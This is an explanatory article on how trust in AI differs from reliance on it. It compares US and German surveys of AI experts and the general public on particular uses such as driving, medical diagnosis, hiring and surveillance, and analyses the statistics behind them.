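# How AI experts and the public differ in their trust of particular uses of AI

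## Trust, reliance and the different kinds of expert

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now drive taxis, read medical scans, screen loan applications and draft news stories, and people differ in how far they trust AI with each of these jobs. Some of the widest differences are between those who build or study AI and everybody else. In surveys that the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, ran in 2024, 51% of AI experts but only 19% of US adults said that AI would do better than people at driving someone from one place to another (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*). Perhaps the experts know the technology and the public has yet to catch up, or perhaps people who choose a career in AI tend to think well of it. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing how well AI does each job, and whether people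 who know more about AI also use it with better judgment.

### Attitude and behaviour

Trust in AI is an attitude, the expectation that a system will do a given job well. Much of the research borrows its definition from engineering psychology, where *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) described trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. In this account, beliefs about a system (for example, that it has worked all year or that a colleague dislikes it) shape the attitude, the attitude shapes the person's intention about whether to use the system, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow.

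Reliance is that last step, the behaviour of acting on an AI system's output or letting the system act. It also depends on circumstances, so it can differ from trust. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, while another may distrust it but use it anyway because the workload is too heavy to manage without it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists saving time, reducing workload and avoiding risk among the factors other than trust that drive reliance.

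Surveys measure trust by asking people about it, while experiments can measure reliance by giving people an AI's advice and recording what they do with it. The two are mostly not closely related, so a survey is a poor substitute for an experiment. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed studies that had measured both and found that the average correlation across people was quite low, so those who trusted automation more did not necessarily depend on it more. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a somewhat stronger but still moderate correlation (0.425) between how far people said they relied on an AI and how often they took its advice. This leaves about four-fifths of the variation in behaviour unexplained, even though people were asked about reliance itself, which ought to track behaviour more closely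 than a question about trust.

Trust and reliance also respond differently when a system gets better or worse. Patton and Wickens found that higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence. In the experiment in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, by contrast, people's dependence on the automation rose and fell with its reliability, but their stated trust did not change. People can even act against their stated attitude. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, describe a cross-cultural study whose participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet changed their judgments about as much after advice from either.

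Experts and the public can therefore differ in their trust without behaving differently. Neither group is necessarily mistaken, since high trust in a good system is sensible. Lee and See call the match between a person's trust and a system's real capabilities "calibration". Trust that exceeds those capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust. Their examples of overtrust include the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its crew failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. As an example of distrust, they cite paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them.

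Two other properties of trust matter for survey questions. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes better systems from worse ones. Someone who gives seven out of ten both to a system that is right 60% of the time and to one that is right 95% of the time has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. A passenger might trust a driverless car on a dry motorway but not in snow, yet would have to give a single answer to a survey question about "driving". Two people who agree about every road and every kind of weather could answer that question differently because they pictured different journeys.

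### Following and overriding

Calibration of trust concerns a system as a whole, not what a person does with an individual answer. The simplest way to describe the use of individual answers is a table with four cells. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) sets out this table for yes-or-no decisions in which a person sees an AI's recommendation and then follows or overrides it.

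| | The user follows the AI | The user overrides the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI is right** | Correct decision | Wrong decision (under-reliance) |
| **The AI is wrong** | Wrong decision (over-reliance) | Correct decision |

Over-reliance is following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance is overriding it when it is right. Calibrated reliance, which much of the literature calls appropriate reliance, means following the AI's right answers and overriding its wrong ones. Some researchers use over-reliance and under-reliance more loosely, for following the AI "too much" or "too little" overall, but the overall rate doesn't show which answers the user overrode. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and a user follows it 90% of the time. The user scores 100% if all the overrides fall on wrong answers, but only 80% if they all fall on right answers.

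Automation bias, the tendency to let an automated system's output replace one's own checking, is one cause of over-reliance. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong recommendation such as a false alarm, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. Both belong in the lower left cell if a system's silence counts as the answer "nothing wrong here". *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review, found both kinds of error where decision aids were imperfect. It also found complacency, a related tendency to pay less attention to automation when other tasks compete for it, in both novices and experts, and simple practice did not eliminate it. Over-reliance can also happen without automation bias. A doctor who examines a scan carefully but is persuaded by a system's wrong reading has over-relied without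 skipping the check.

Algorithm aversion, by contrast, is people's tendency to choose a human forecaster over a statistical algorithm that forecasts better. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named it in *Algorithm Aversion*. In their first study, 361 participants played an admissions officer predicting how well real business students had done. Some first watched a statistical model make 15 predictions, some made 15 of their own and saw the results, some did both and some did neither. Each then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own estimates or the model's for ten more students. Across the paper's five studies, people who had seen the model make predictions, and therefore make errors, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human forecaster.

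Under this definition, rejecting an algorithm counts as aversion only if the algorithm is better than the alternative. A specialist who ignores a tool that is worse than their own judgment is right to do so. A low trust score on a survey is therefore not evidence of aversion until someone has compared the AI with what people would use instead.

### One AI and three users

How much people trust an AI can be a poor guide to the results they get with it. For example, three people might use an AI that answers 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly.

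| | Wrong answers overridden (of 100) | Right answers overridden (of 900) | Share of answers followed | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100 |
| User B | 60 | 45 | 89.5% | 85 |
| User C | 90 | 270 | 64% | 280 |

The final number of errors is the AI's 100 errors, minus the wrong answers the user corrects, plus the right answers the user changes to wrong ones. User B ends up with 100 − 60 + 45 = 85 errors, and User C with 100 − 90 + 270 = 280. Overriding the AI therefore reduces the expected number of errors only when its answer is more likely than not to be wrong. The AI was wrong in 60 of the 105 answers User B overrode, but in only 90 of the 360 that User C overrode.

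User C catches more of the AI's mistakes than anyone else but has by far the worst results. In practice, those 90 corrections could make User C look vigilant. Even choosing which answers to override more carefully would not have let User C match the AI alone. User C made 360 overrides, but the AI gave only 100 wrong answers, so at least 260 overrides had to replace a right answer with a wrong one. Schoeffer and colleagues prove that a user will always do worse than the AI alone if the percentage of its answers they follow is less than twice its accuracy minus 100%. That minimum is 80% for an AI that is 90% accurate. For one that is 99% accurate, it is 98%, which leaves a human checker very little room to disagree and still be useful.

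User A's trust may be perfectly calibrated, even though always following the AI puts 100 decisions in the over-reliance cell. A person who knows that the AI is right 90% of the time, but cannot tell which answers are wrong, can do no better than to follow it every time. Overriding 100 answers at random would, on average, spoil 90 right ones and catch 10 wrong ones, for 180 errors in all. User B can spot wrong answers, and User A could not gain that ability by trusting the AI more or less.

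If a pollster asked the three how much they trusted the AI, A would probably report the most trust, followed by B and then C. But B has the best results, followed by A and then C. Less trust can therefore go with better results or much worse ones, and a survey that measures only trust cannot show which.

*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 223 dermatologists judged 24 images of skin lesions as benign or malignant, first unaided and then with an AI's advice. The researchers made the advice wrong on five images. Doctors who started out wrong switched to the right answer in only 139 of the 1,384 cases where the AI was right, and doctors who started out right kept their answer in 487 of the 569 cases where the AI was wrong. The doctors' accuracy rose by about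 one percentage point, to 65%, whereas always following the AI would have given 79%. Part of that shortfall comes from the scoring, which counted undecided answers near the middle of the scale as errors, but these doctors were still clearly closer to User C than to User A.

Self-reported trust explained 5.8% of the variation in how far the dermatologists moved towards the advice. Those who trusted the AI more were more likely to accept its advice when it was right and less likely to resist it when it was wrong. Higher trust therefore moved them from C's end of the range towards A's, but did not make them more like B.

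The same data show why experimenters often ask for an answer before showing the advice. The dermatologists gave a wrong final answer 625 times when the AI was also wrong, but in 543 of those cases their first answer was already wrong. In the other 82, they abandoned a right answer after seeing the advice. If the researchers had recorded only final decisions, all 625 cases would have looked like over-reliance. Schoeffer and colleagues point out a drawback of the method, which is that people may cling to a first answer they would never have formed in ordinary work.

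### Who counts as an expert

An AI expert is someone whose research or work is in AI or machine learning. A domain professional, such as a radiologist or pilot, is an expert in the task that the AI assists with and may know little about how the AI works. AI-literate users know something about how AI works, as measured by a test or self-report, and need not have a professional stake in the technology or the task. These groups can overlap. For example, a radiologist who trains image classifiers is both an AI expert and a domain professional.

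In the 1,000-case example, an AI expert may have a good idea that a system of a certain type will be right about 900 times, and of the conditions in which it tends to fail. A dermatologist can look at the lesion. Since catching a wrong answer takes evidence about the particular case, AI expertise probably helps mainly in judging how much to trust the system overall, and domain expertise mainly in deciding which answers to override.

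The findings on domain professionals do not clearly fit that expectation. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 1986 study by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen in which people with domain expertise relied less on algorithmic forecasts and performed worse as a result. Among the dermatologists studied by Küper and colleagues, those with longer medical experience also relied less on the AI, and its advice improved their accuracy no more than it improved that of their juniors. By contrast, Lee and See report a 1996 study by Riley in which pilots trusted and relied on automation more than students did. They attribute this to pilots being used to automation, which is a separate kind of experience from experience of the task, though pilots gain both in their work.

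Studies often don't separate these kinds of expertise. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance from people's behaviour. Twenty used novices, and the review puts the other two under a single heading, "Domain/AI Users". Küper and colleagues note that earlier researchers had measured "technology expertise" variously as attitudes to automation, experience with computers and innovativeness in IT. In their own sample, an affinity for technology had no detectable effect on reliance, while medical experience did. A finding that "experts" rely on AI less, or more wisely, could therefore be true of doctors but not of machine-learning researchers, so it needs to be checked against who took part.

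People who agree about how well an AI performs may still disagree about whether anyone should use it, because they may set different deployment thresholds. A deployment threshold is the level of performance or safety a system must reach before it may be used for a given job. Where people set it depends partly on facts about the system and partly on which errors they will accept, and from whom.

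## Surveys that put the same questions to AI experts and the public

Two research teams have asked AI experts and the public the same questions about particular uses of AI. McClain and colleagues asked Americans in 2024 whether AI would do each of eight jobs better or worse than the people who do them now. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, asked a mostly German sample to rate 71 statements about what AI might do or cause within ten years. Experts were more favourable overall in both surveys, but the gap depends heavily on the job. It is wide for driving and medicine and narrow for hiring. For a few uses, such as songwriting and surveillance, experts were warier than the public.

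### Who took part

McClain and colleagues surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024, all from a standing panel that the Pew Research Center recruits by writing to randomly chosen home addresses. They weighted the answers to match the adult population by education, race, party and other characteristics. To find experts, they listed authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences held in 2023 and 2024 and identified 8,377 who appeared to live in the United States. Between August and October 2024, 1,013 of them completed an online survey after confirming that their work or research related to AI.

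The survey defined AI experts broadly. The conferences included NeurIPS, a leading meeting for machine-learning research, as well as trade events and meetings on AI ethics, law and government. The sample therefore mixes people who build AI with people who apply it in business or study its effects. About three-quarters were men, two-thirds worked at a college or university, and 40% were students.

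Only 12% of the listed experts took part. The public's response rate was 3%, counting people who declined to join the panel or later left it as non-respondents. The researchers could adjust the public sample to match census figures, but no such figures exist for AI experts. The expert percentages therefore describe only the people who answered, who may be more or less enthusiastic about AI than their colleagues.

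Brauner and colleagues recruited 1,354 people through a panel company, aiming to match the German population by age, gender, social status and region. They kept 1,100 after removing people who rushed, did not finish or failed an attention check. They recruited experts through their own academic contacts and by emailing authors and conference speakers, whom they encouraged to forward the invitation. They contacted about 450 researchers and received 119 usable responses, 77 of them from Germany. The 119 respondents had at least basic knowledge of AI and more than a year's experience in the field, but fewer than half (57) described themselves as experts or recognised authorities. Most of the others chose "well-informed".

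The German expert sample is thus smaller and less systematic than the American one. The study's advantage is its range of uses, which includes several that the American survey left out, such as teaching, flying aircraft and watching people in public. *Charting the AI perception gap* (2026) appeared in *AI & Society* in April 2026, and its August 2025 preprint lists both groups' average ratings of every statement.

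### Eight jobs, compared with the people who do them

McClain and colleagues asked people to compare AI "today", task by task, with workers paid to do the same thing. Participants could answer that AI would do better, worse or about the same, or that they were not sure. The table gives percentages, and most of the respondents not shown in each row answered "about the same".

| Job | Better: experts | Better: public | Worse: experts | Worse: public | Not sure: experts | Not sure: public |
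|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive someone from one place to another | 51 | 19 | 26 | 37 | 5 | 23 |
| Provide customer service | 42 | 19 | 38 | 47 | 4 | 16 |
| Decide who gets a loan | 41 | 19 | 31 | 39 | 10 | 23 |
| Make a medical diagnosis | 41 | 26 | 31 | 33 | 9 | 26 |
| Write a news story | 33 | 19 | 47 | 41 | 4 | 20 |
| Decide who gets parole | 20 | 10 | 48 | 49 | 16 | 29 |
| Make a hiring decision | 19 | 11 | 55 | 51 | 8 | 22 |
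| Write a song | 16 | 14 | 62 | 43 | 6 | 23 |

For every job, a larger share of experts than of the public said "better", but the difference ranged from 32 percentage points for driving to 2 for songwriting. With samples of this size, sampling error could easily produce a difference of up to about 3.5 points, so the two groups are effectively tied on songwriting.

Driving was the only one of these eight jobs that a majority of experts expected AI to do better than people. More experts said "worse" than "better" for news, parole, hiring and songwriting. The public leaned towards "worse" on all eight and came closest to an even split on diagnosis. Parole, hiring and songwriting had the three lowest "better" shares in both groups, so experts and the public disagree more about how good AI is than about which jobs suit it least.

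The answer "about the same" matters for deployment because a patient with no doctor nearby, for example, might gladly use an AI that is only as good as one. Counting "about the same" together with "better", 68% of experts and 39% of the public thought AI would at least match people at driving, and 59% and 41% thought so for diagnosis. Most experts also thought so for loan decisions and customer service. Even with both answers counted, no job reached a majority among the public.

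On three of the jobs, experts were more likely than the public to say that AI would do worse: songwriting (62% against 43%), news (47% against 41%) and hiring (55% against 51%). These differences arise partly because more of the public had no opinion. About a fifth of the public was unsure about each job, compared with 8% of experts or fewer. Among people who gave an opinion, 66% of the public and 60% of experts said AI would do worse at hiring. For news the shares were almost equal, at 51% and 49%. Experts were still clearly more negative only about songwriting, by 66% to 57%.

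The same adjustment narrows some of the gaps in the experts' favour. For diagnosis, the difference in the share saying "better" falls from 15 points to about 10, because a quarter of the public was undecided. For driving, it falls only from 32 points to 29. The adjustment assumes that undecided people would have split like everyone else, which nobody has tested. Still, it suggests that indecision accounts for about a third of the diagnosis gap and very little of the driving gap.

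### Twenty-year forecasts and important decisions

McClain and colleagues also asked how AI would affect ten areas of American life over the next 20 years. Each person answered about five of the questions, so about 500 experts and 2,700 members of the public answered each one. The table combines "very" and "somewhat" positive answers, and does the same for negative answers. Some of its percentages are sums of rounded figures, so they may be off by one percentage point.

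| Area | Positive: experts | Positive: public | Negative: experts | Negative: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 84 | 44 | 4 | 19 |
| How people do their jobs | 73 | 23 | 9 | 36 |
| The economy | 69 | 21 | 9 | 31 |
| K-12 (school) education | 61 | 24 | 20 | 34 |
| Arts and entertainment | 48 | 20 | 28 | 39 |
| The environment | 36 | 20 | 38 | 25 |
| The criminal justice system | 32 | 18 | 31 | 32 |
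| Personal relationships | 21 | 8 | 43 | 47 |
| The news people get | 18 | 10 | 56 | 51 |
| Elections | 11 | 9 | 61 | 50 |

Experts were more likely than the public to forecast a positive effect, by 40 points for medical care and 50 for how people do their jobs, but by only 8 for news and 2 for elections. They were also clearly more likely to forecast harm to elections and to the environment. More experts than members of the public forecast benefit to the environment too, because only 5% of experts were unsure, compared with 30% of the public. Experts mostly agree that AI will harm elections, but they are divided about its effect on the environment.

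These forecasts measure something different from trust in AI to do a job. Although 84% of experts expected AI to improve medical care, only 41% said that current AI would diagnose better than a doctor. An expert could hold both views by expecting AI to improve over 20 years, or to help doctors without outperforming them. Someone could also forecast harm to elections because AI is good at imitating people and producing plausible falsehoods. Similar shares of experts (70%) and the public (66%) were very or extremely concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, and 55% of each group said the same about bias in AI's decisions.

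The groups were much further apart on job losses, which greatly concerned 56% of the public and 25% of experts. Yet experts were more likely than the public to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers (62% against 33%), which fits their higher opinion of AI's driving. They were less likely to expect job losses for doctors (18% against 28%), even though they were more confident in AI's medical benefits.

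One question used the word "trust", asking whether AI would ever reach a point where respondents would trust it to make important decisions for them. Among experts, 51% said yes and 33% said no, compared with 13% and 63% of the public. Male experts were much more likely than female experts to say yes. The 38-point gap in yes answers is wider than the gap on any of the eight jobs. But the question didn't specify a decision or a level of performance, so people may have had very different decisions in mind. Because it asked about "ever", an expert who expects great progress could also say yes without trusting any existing system.

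### German ratings of risk and value

Each participant in the German study rated 15 of the 71 statements, chosen at random. Brauner and colleagues asked how likely each development was within ten years, how much risk it posed to the participant personally, how useful it would be, and whether it would be positive or negative if it came true (its "value"). Participants answered on six-point scales with no neutral option, and the researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100. A positive number means high risk in the risk columns below and a favourable view in the value columns.

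| Within ten years, AI… | Risk: experts | Risk: public | Value: experts | Value: public | Value gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| decides on medical treatments | +13 | +46 | +39 | −15 | +54 |
| takes off, flies and lands aircraft autonomously | −13 | +37 | +44 | −7 | +51 |
| drives cars independently | −11 | +36 | +50 | +4 | +46 |
| carries out medical diagnoses | +5 | +21 | +61 | +16 | +45 |
| teaches students | +4 | +27 | +22 | −12 | +35 |
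| administers justice in legal matters | +40 | +65 | −12 | −43 | +31 |
| decides on hiring, promotions and dismissals | +56 | +58 | −22 | −46 | +24 |
| decides who gets an important loan | +29 | +42 | −17 | −33 | +16 |
| prevents crimes | +32 | +15 | −3 | +12 | −15 |
| writes news independently | +70 | +50 | −39 | −23 | −16 |
| supervises our behaviour in public | +62 | +46 | −51 | −22 | −29 |

A positive gap means experts gave the higher value rating. Because of rounding, a few gaps are a point off the difference between the ratings beside them. Experts were much more favourable than the public to AI that drives, flies or practises medicine. They were less favourable to AI that prevents crimes, writes news or watches people in public, and saw more personal risk in all three.

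Ratings of value are a less direct measure of trust than answers to the American question about who would do a job better. Someone could expect AI to decide court cases competently and still think it wrong to let a machine judge people. Crime prevention may be an example. Experts rated AI as much more likely to prevent crimes within ten years than the public did (+39 against −6 on the likelihood scale), but valued the idea slightly less. Low confidence in AI's ability is therefore unlikely to explain their lower rating. They may have been thinking of how AI would prevent crimes, for example by watching everyone, but the study did not ask for reasons.

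Experts and the public also disagreed about the danger of driverless cars. The public rated the personal risk at +36 and the experts at −11, although both groups thought that AI would probably drive cars within ten years (+69 for the public, +60 for the experts). The public rated the value of driverless cars close to neutral (+4), which suggests mixed feelings more than outright rejection.

The public also rated two medical uses of AI very differently. It rated AI diagnosis at +16, the highest of its eleven value ratings in the table, but AI that decides on treatment at −15. About 230 people rated each statement, so the 31-point difference is far too large to be chance. It suggests that many people would welcome an AI's opinion about what is wrong with them but would not want AI to decide their treatment. A single question about "AI in healthcare" would have missed this difference.

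Across all 71 statements, experts rated value at −4 on average and the public at −20. Experts also saw less risk (+19 against +35) and more benefit (+15 against −5), and gave risk less weight than the public did when judging value. The absolute averages mean little, because the list includes developments that almost nobody would welcome, such as AI destroying humanity. How each group rated the statements relative to one another is more informative, and the two groups were close on this. The correlation between their average value ratings was 0.86, where 1 would mean perfect agreement on how the statements compare.

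### Which gaps could be chance

Each of the 1,219 participants saw only 15 of the 71 statements, so a typical statement was rated by about 25 experts (119 × 15 ÷ 71) and 232 members of the public (1,100 × 15 ÷ 71). An average of 25 people's answers can vary a lot depending on who they are.

How far it can move depends on how widely the answers vary. Brauner and colleagues report standard deviations for value, a measure of that spread, of 60.9 points among experts and 57.8 among the public. The standard error of the gap, which is the typical size of its random fluctuation, is then:

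√(60.9² ÷ 25 + 57.8² ÷ 232) ≈ √(148 + 14) ≈ 12.8 points

Multiplying this by 1.96 gives a threshold of 25 points. If the two groups held the same view of a statement, chance would produce a larger gap about one time in twenty.

The gaps for treatment decisions, flying, driving and diagnosis are all well above the threshold, at 45 points or more. Teaching (35) and justice (31) are also above it, while hiring (24) is just below and loans (16) are well below. Experts rated three uses lower than the public did. Of these, surveillance in public (29) is above the threshold, but news (16) and crime prevention (15) are below it. Experts may really be warier than the public of AI-written news and AI crime prevention, but these ratings alone are not enough to establish that.

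The threshold of 25 points is probably a little too strict. The standard deviations appear to pool the ratings of all 71 statements, so they reflect differences between statements as well as disagreement about each one. Removing the variation between the statements' averages lowers the threshold to about 20 points, which hiring would pass but loans, news and crime prevention would still fail.

With 71 statements, three or four gaps would exceed the 25-point threshold by chance even if experts and the public agreed about everything. A standard correction for making 71 comparisons raises the threshold to about 43 points. Only the four gaps in the table on driving, flying, diagnosis and treatment are that large, so they are the study's firmest findings about particular uses. The gap on surveillance falls below the higher threshold, so that finding needs support from other evidence.

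The other statements lend some support to this. Experts gave lower value ratings than the public to 19 of the 71, by more than 25 points in six cases. Five of the six describe outcomes that few people would want: AI destroying humanity, seeing humans as a threat, dividing society, favouring certain groups and being a tool for criminals. Experts rated the destruction of humanity at −81 and the public rated it at −43. This gap mainly shows that experts used the ends of the scale more readily, as they also did for good outcomes, and is hardly evidence that they trust AI less. Only the sixth, surveillance in public, is a job someone might give to AI.

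The experts' more extreme ratings probably don't fully explain the gap on surveillance, because the two groups also ranked it differently. Experts gave it the ninth-lowest value of the 71 statements, while the public put it near the middle. Experts also gave lower ratings than the public to AI that supervises people's private lives (−67 against −51), knows everything about them (−63 against −47) and knows their secrets (−50 against −46). Across these three statements and the one on surveillance in public, the average gap is 16 points, with a margin of error of roughly 13. This is fair evidence that the academics in this sample disliked being watched by AI more than the German public did.

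In the American survey, the public was more worried about privacy than the experts were. About 70% of the public and 60% of experts were very or extremely concerned about AI misusing people's personal information. The German result therefore does not show that AI experts everywhere are warier about privacy. Imagining the Digital Future's *Comparing general public views with expert opinions* offers a weaker comparison, between a national sample of US adults and a "non-scientific" canvassing of experts from around the world. Privacy topped both groups' lists of areas where AI would do more harm than good by 2040. The German and American results might differ because of the wording. The American question is about misuse of data, which may or may not happen, whereas the German statements describe surveillance as already happening and ask how good or bad that would be.

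A larger sample of experts would settle most of these doubts. The experts account for 148 of the 162 units under the square root in the calculation above, so even if every adult in Germany had taken part, the threshold would have fallen only from 25 points to 24. For a gap of 15 points to count as firm, the researchers would have needed about 400 experts, more than three times as many as they had.

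### What the two surveys show together

The evidence that experts view AI more favourably than the public does is strongest for driving and diagnosis. Experts were clearly more favourable about both uses in both surveys, even though the researchers asked different questions in different countries and found their experts in different ways. In the American survey, the gap on driving was about twice as wide as the gap on diagnosis, while in the German survey the two gaps were almost the same size. The American public rated AI higher at diagnosis than at any of the other seven jobs.

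Both experts and the public viewed AI unfavourably for hiring and for decisions about crime and punishment. Only 19% of American experts thought AI would make better hiring decisions than people, and 20% thought it would make better parole decisions. In the German study, experts gave negative value ratings to AI that decides on hiring or administers justice, and the public's ratings were lower still.

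Experts' views on loans were less consistent. Among American experts, 41% said that AI would make loan decisions better than people and 31% said it would do worse, yet the experts in the German study gave AI loan decisions a value of −17. This may only reflect differences between the samples. But the two results are also compatible, because an expert could believe that software predicts repayment more accurately than a bank employee and still dislike letting software decide who may borrow.

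Neither survey clearly shows that experts trust AI with news less than the public does. American experts were more likely than the public to say that AI would write a news story better (33% against 19%), but also more likely to say it would write one worse, because few of them were undecided. In the German survey, experts were more cautious than the public by 16 points, which falls short of the threshold. Both surveys show that experts have a low opinion of AI's role in news, despite their general optimism about AI. Experts in the German survey rated AI-written news at −39, and 56% of the American experts expected AI to harm the news people get.

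Songwriting is the clearest case in which experts are more sceptical than the public about how well AI can do a job. In the German study, however, experts gave AI that creates valuable works of art for sale a value of +3, while the public gave it −16. The 19-point gap is too small to rule out chance, but there is no sign here that the experts' doubts about AI songs extend to a general dislike of AI art.

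### Newer figures

The American answers are more than two years old, and the question was about AI "today". AI has advanced a lot since 2024, so the same people could answer differently now even if they judge it by the same standards. The German ratings are about AI ten years ahead, so they depend less on what AI could do at the time of the survey.

The American figures nevertheless remain a standard reference. Rossi (2026) reports in *When experts and the public see AI differently* that Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, a yearly review of the field, still used the 2024 surveys to compare experts with the public.

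More recent data cover only the public. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,519 US adults online in October 2025. They asked about AI in general and about generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, but not about particular uses. Their results therefore cannot show whether Americans have become more willing to trust AI to drive or to diagnose illness. About 49% thought AI would be very or extremely risky for society, but only 24% thought it would be that risky for themselves. About a quarter expected it to be very or extremely beneficial for society.

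Their questions about generative AI come closer to measuring trust in performance. About 49% agreed at least somewhat that these systems can produce reliable content, and 26% disagreed. Only 22% agreed that they "can make the right decisions without human supervision", and 53% disagreed. Much of the American public seems to think AI can do useful work but not to trust it to decide alone. Germans drew a similar distinction between diagnosing an illness and deciding how to treat it.

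## What explains the gap, and what the surveys cannot show

Experts might view AI more favourably than the public because of who answered the surveys, what experts stand to gain, what they value or what they know. If sampling contributes to the gap, the real difference is smaller than the one measured. If experts have more to gain from AI, both groups could be right about their own prospects. Better information might close a gap caused by differences in knowledge, but it would do little about one caused by differences in values.

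### Who answered

Most of the American experts were men, and men were more positive about AI than women, both among experts and among the public. Among experts, 63% of men and 36% of women told McClain and colleagues that AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Among the public, 22% of men and 12% of women said so. With equal numbers of men and women, the expert figure would have been (63 + 36) ÷ 2 = 49.5% instead of 56%. The public's figure was 17%, so the gap would have been 32.5 percentage points instead of 39.

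The same adjustment works for other questions with a published split by gender. The table gives percentages, and the gaps are in percentage points.

| Answer | Male experts | Female experts | All experts | Experts, half of each | Public | Gap | Adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the US | 63 | 36 | 56 | 49.5 | 17 | 39 | 32.5 |
| More excited than concerned about AI | 53 | 30 | 47 | 41.5 | 11 | 36 | 30.5 |
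| Would one day trust AI with important decisions | 58 | 30 | 51 | 44 | 13 | 38 | 31 |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm them | 81 | 64 | 76 | 72.5 | 24 | 52 | 48.5 |
| AI will be good for medical care | 89 | 72 | 84 | 80.5 | 44 | 40 | 36.5 |
| AI will be good for the environment | 43 | 18 | 36 | 30.5 | 20 | 16 | 10.5 |

Gender accounts for about a third of the gap on the environment but less than a fifth of each of the other gaps. McClain and colleagues don't give this breakdown for the eight jobs, so gender's effect on the 32-point gap over driving is unknown.

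An even split between men and women suits a comparison with the public, but not an estimate of what the field as a whole thinks, because most AI researchers are men. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) invited authors from two leading machine-learning conferences to take a survey. Men made up 91% of those who answered and 89% of those who did not. If 90% of the American experts had been men, their figure for AI's effect on the country would have been about 60%, and the gap would have been wider.

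The experts and the public also differed in racial makeup. Half of the American experts were Asian, and among the public, Asian adults were more positive about AI's effect on the country (31%) than White, Black or Hispanic adults (15% to 19%). If the public had the experts' racial mix, the share who were positive would rise from 17% to about 24%. If it had their gender mix, the share would rise to about 20%. If the two effects add up, the share becomes 27%, still 29 points below the experts'. This is a rough estimate, partly because the figure for Asian adults represents only those who speak English. It also does not adjust for education. About 86% of the experts had a postgraduate degree, and the published tables do not show how highly educated members of the public answered.

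The 88% of listed experts who did not complete the survey may also have had different opinions. The full list would be no more positive than the public only if about 12% or fewer of the missing experts expected AI to be good for the country (0.12 × 56 + 0.88 × 12 ≈ 17). That would make them gloomier than the public, which is hard to believe. But if 34% of the missing experts were positive, the figure for the whole list would be about 37%, which would halve the gap.

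Indecision explains about a third of the gap on medical diagnosis, but not the gap on AI's overall effect. Excluding people who were unsure about the overall effect raises the experts' figure to 60% and the public's to 20%, so the gap stays at about 39 points. On trusting AI with important decisions, excluding unsure people widens the gap from 38 points to 44, because most members of the public who had an opinion said no.

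The wording of the question makes more difference. When McClain and colleagues asked about AI's effect on ten areas of life instead of the whole country, an average of 45% of experts and 20% of the public expected a positive effect. The gap was about 26 points, compared with 39 for the general question. A different list would have given a different average, but the comparison suggests that asking about "AI" in general makes the groups look further apart. One reason may be that they picture different things. About 79% of experts thought people in the United States interact with AI at least several times a day, while only 27% of the public said they did so themselves. Many experts were probably counting software that other people would not call AI, such as the programs that choose which posts appear on social media.

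### What experts stand to gain

About three-quarters of experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with a quarter of the public. Both groups may be right, because demand for AI skills helps people who have them, while a cashier or a translator may have good reason to expect harm. People can therefore give very different answers about personal benefit even if they agree about what AI can do.

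It is harder to tell whether experts' interests affect their judgment of AI in general. One test is to compare experts at private companies, many of which sell or use AI, with experts at colleges and universities. The table gives percentages from the American survey.

| Answer | Company experts | University experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the US | 63 | 55 | 17 |
| More excited than concerned about AI | 54 | 45 | 11 |
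| AI is more likely to benefit than harm them | 80 | 75 | 24 |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their lives | 50 | 61 | 55 |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 39 | 60 | 59 |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 48 | 56 | 62 |

Only about 210 of the experts worked for companies, so chance could easily produce differences of up to 7 or 8 points between their answers and those of university experts. Company experts may therefore be only slightly more optimistic about AI than university experts, or no more optimistic at all. Working for a company does not appear to be the main source of experts' optimism, because university experts answered far more like company experts than like the public.

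Confidence in companies is the exception. University experts were as doubtful as the public that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, while experts working in industry were much less doubtful. They may know more about how carefully their employers work, or they may be inclined to think well of those employers. Either way, the answers show that a person can expect a lot from AI and still distrust the businesses that make it.

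However, where experts work is only a rough measure of their stake in AI. University researchers also depend on AI for grants, promotion and job offers, and they may have chosen the field because they believed in it. A better test would need people who know AI equally well but gain nothing from its success, and such people are hard to find.

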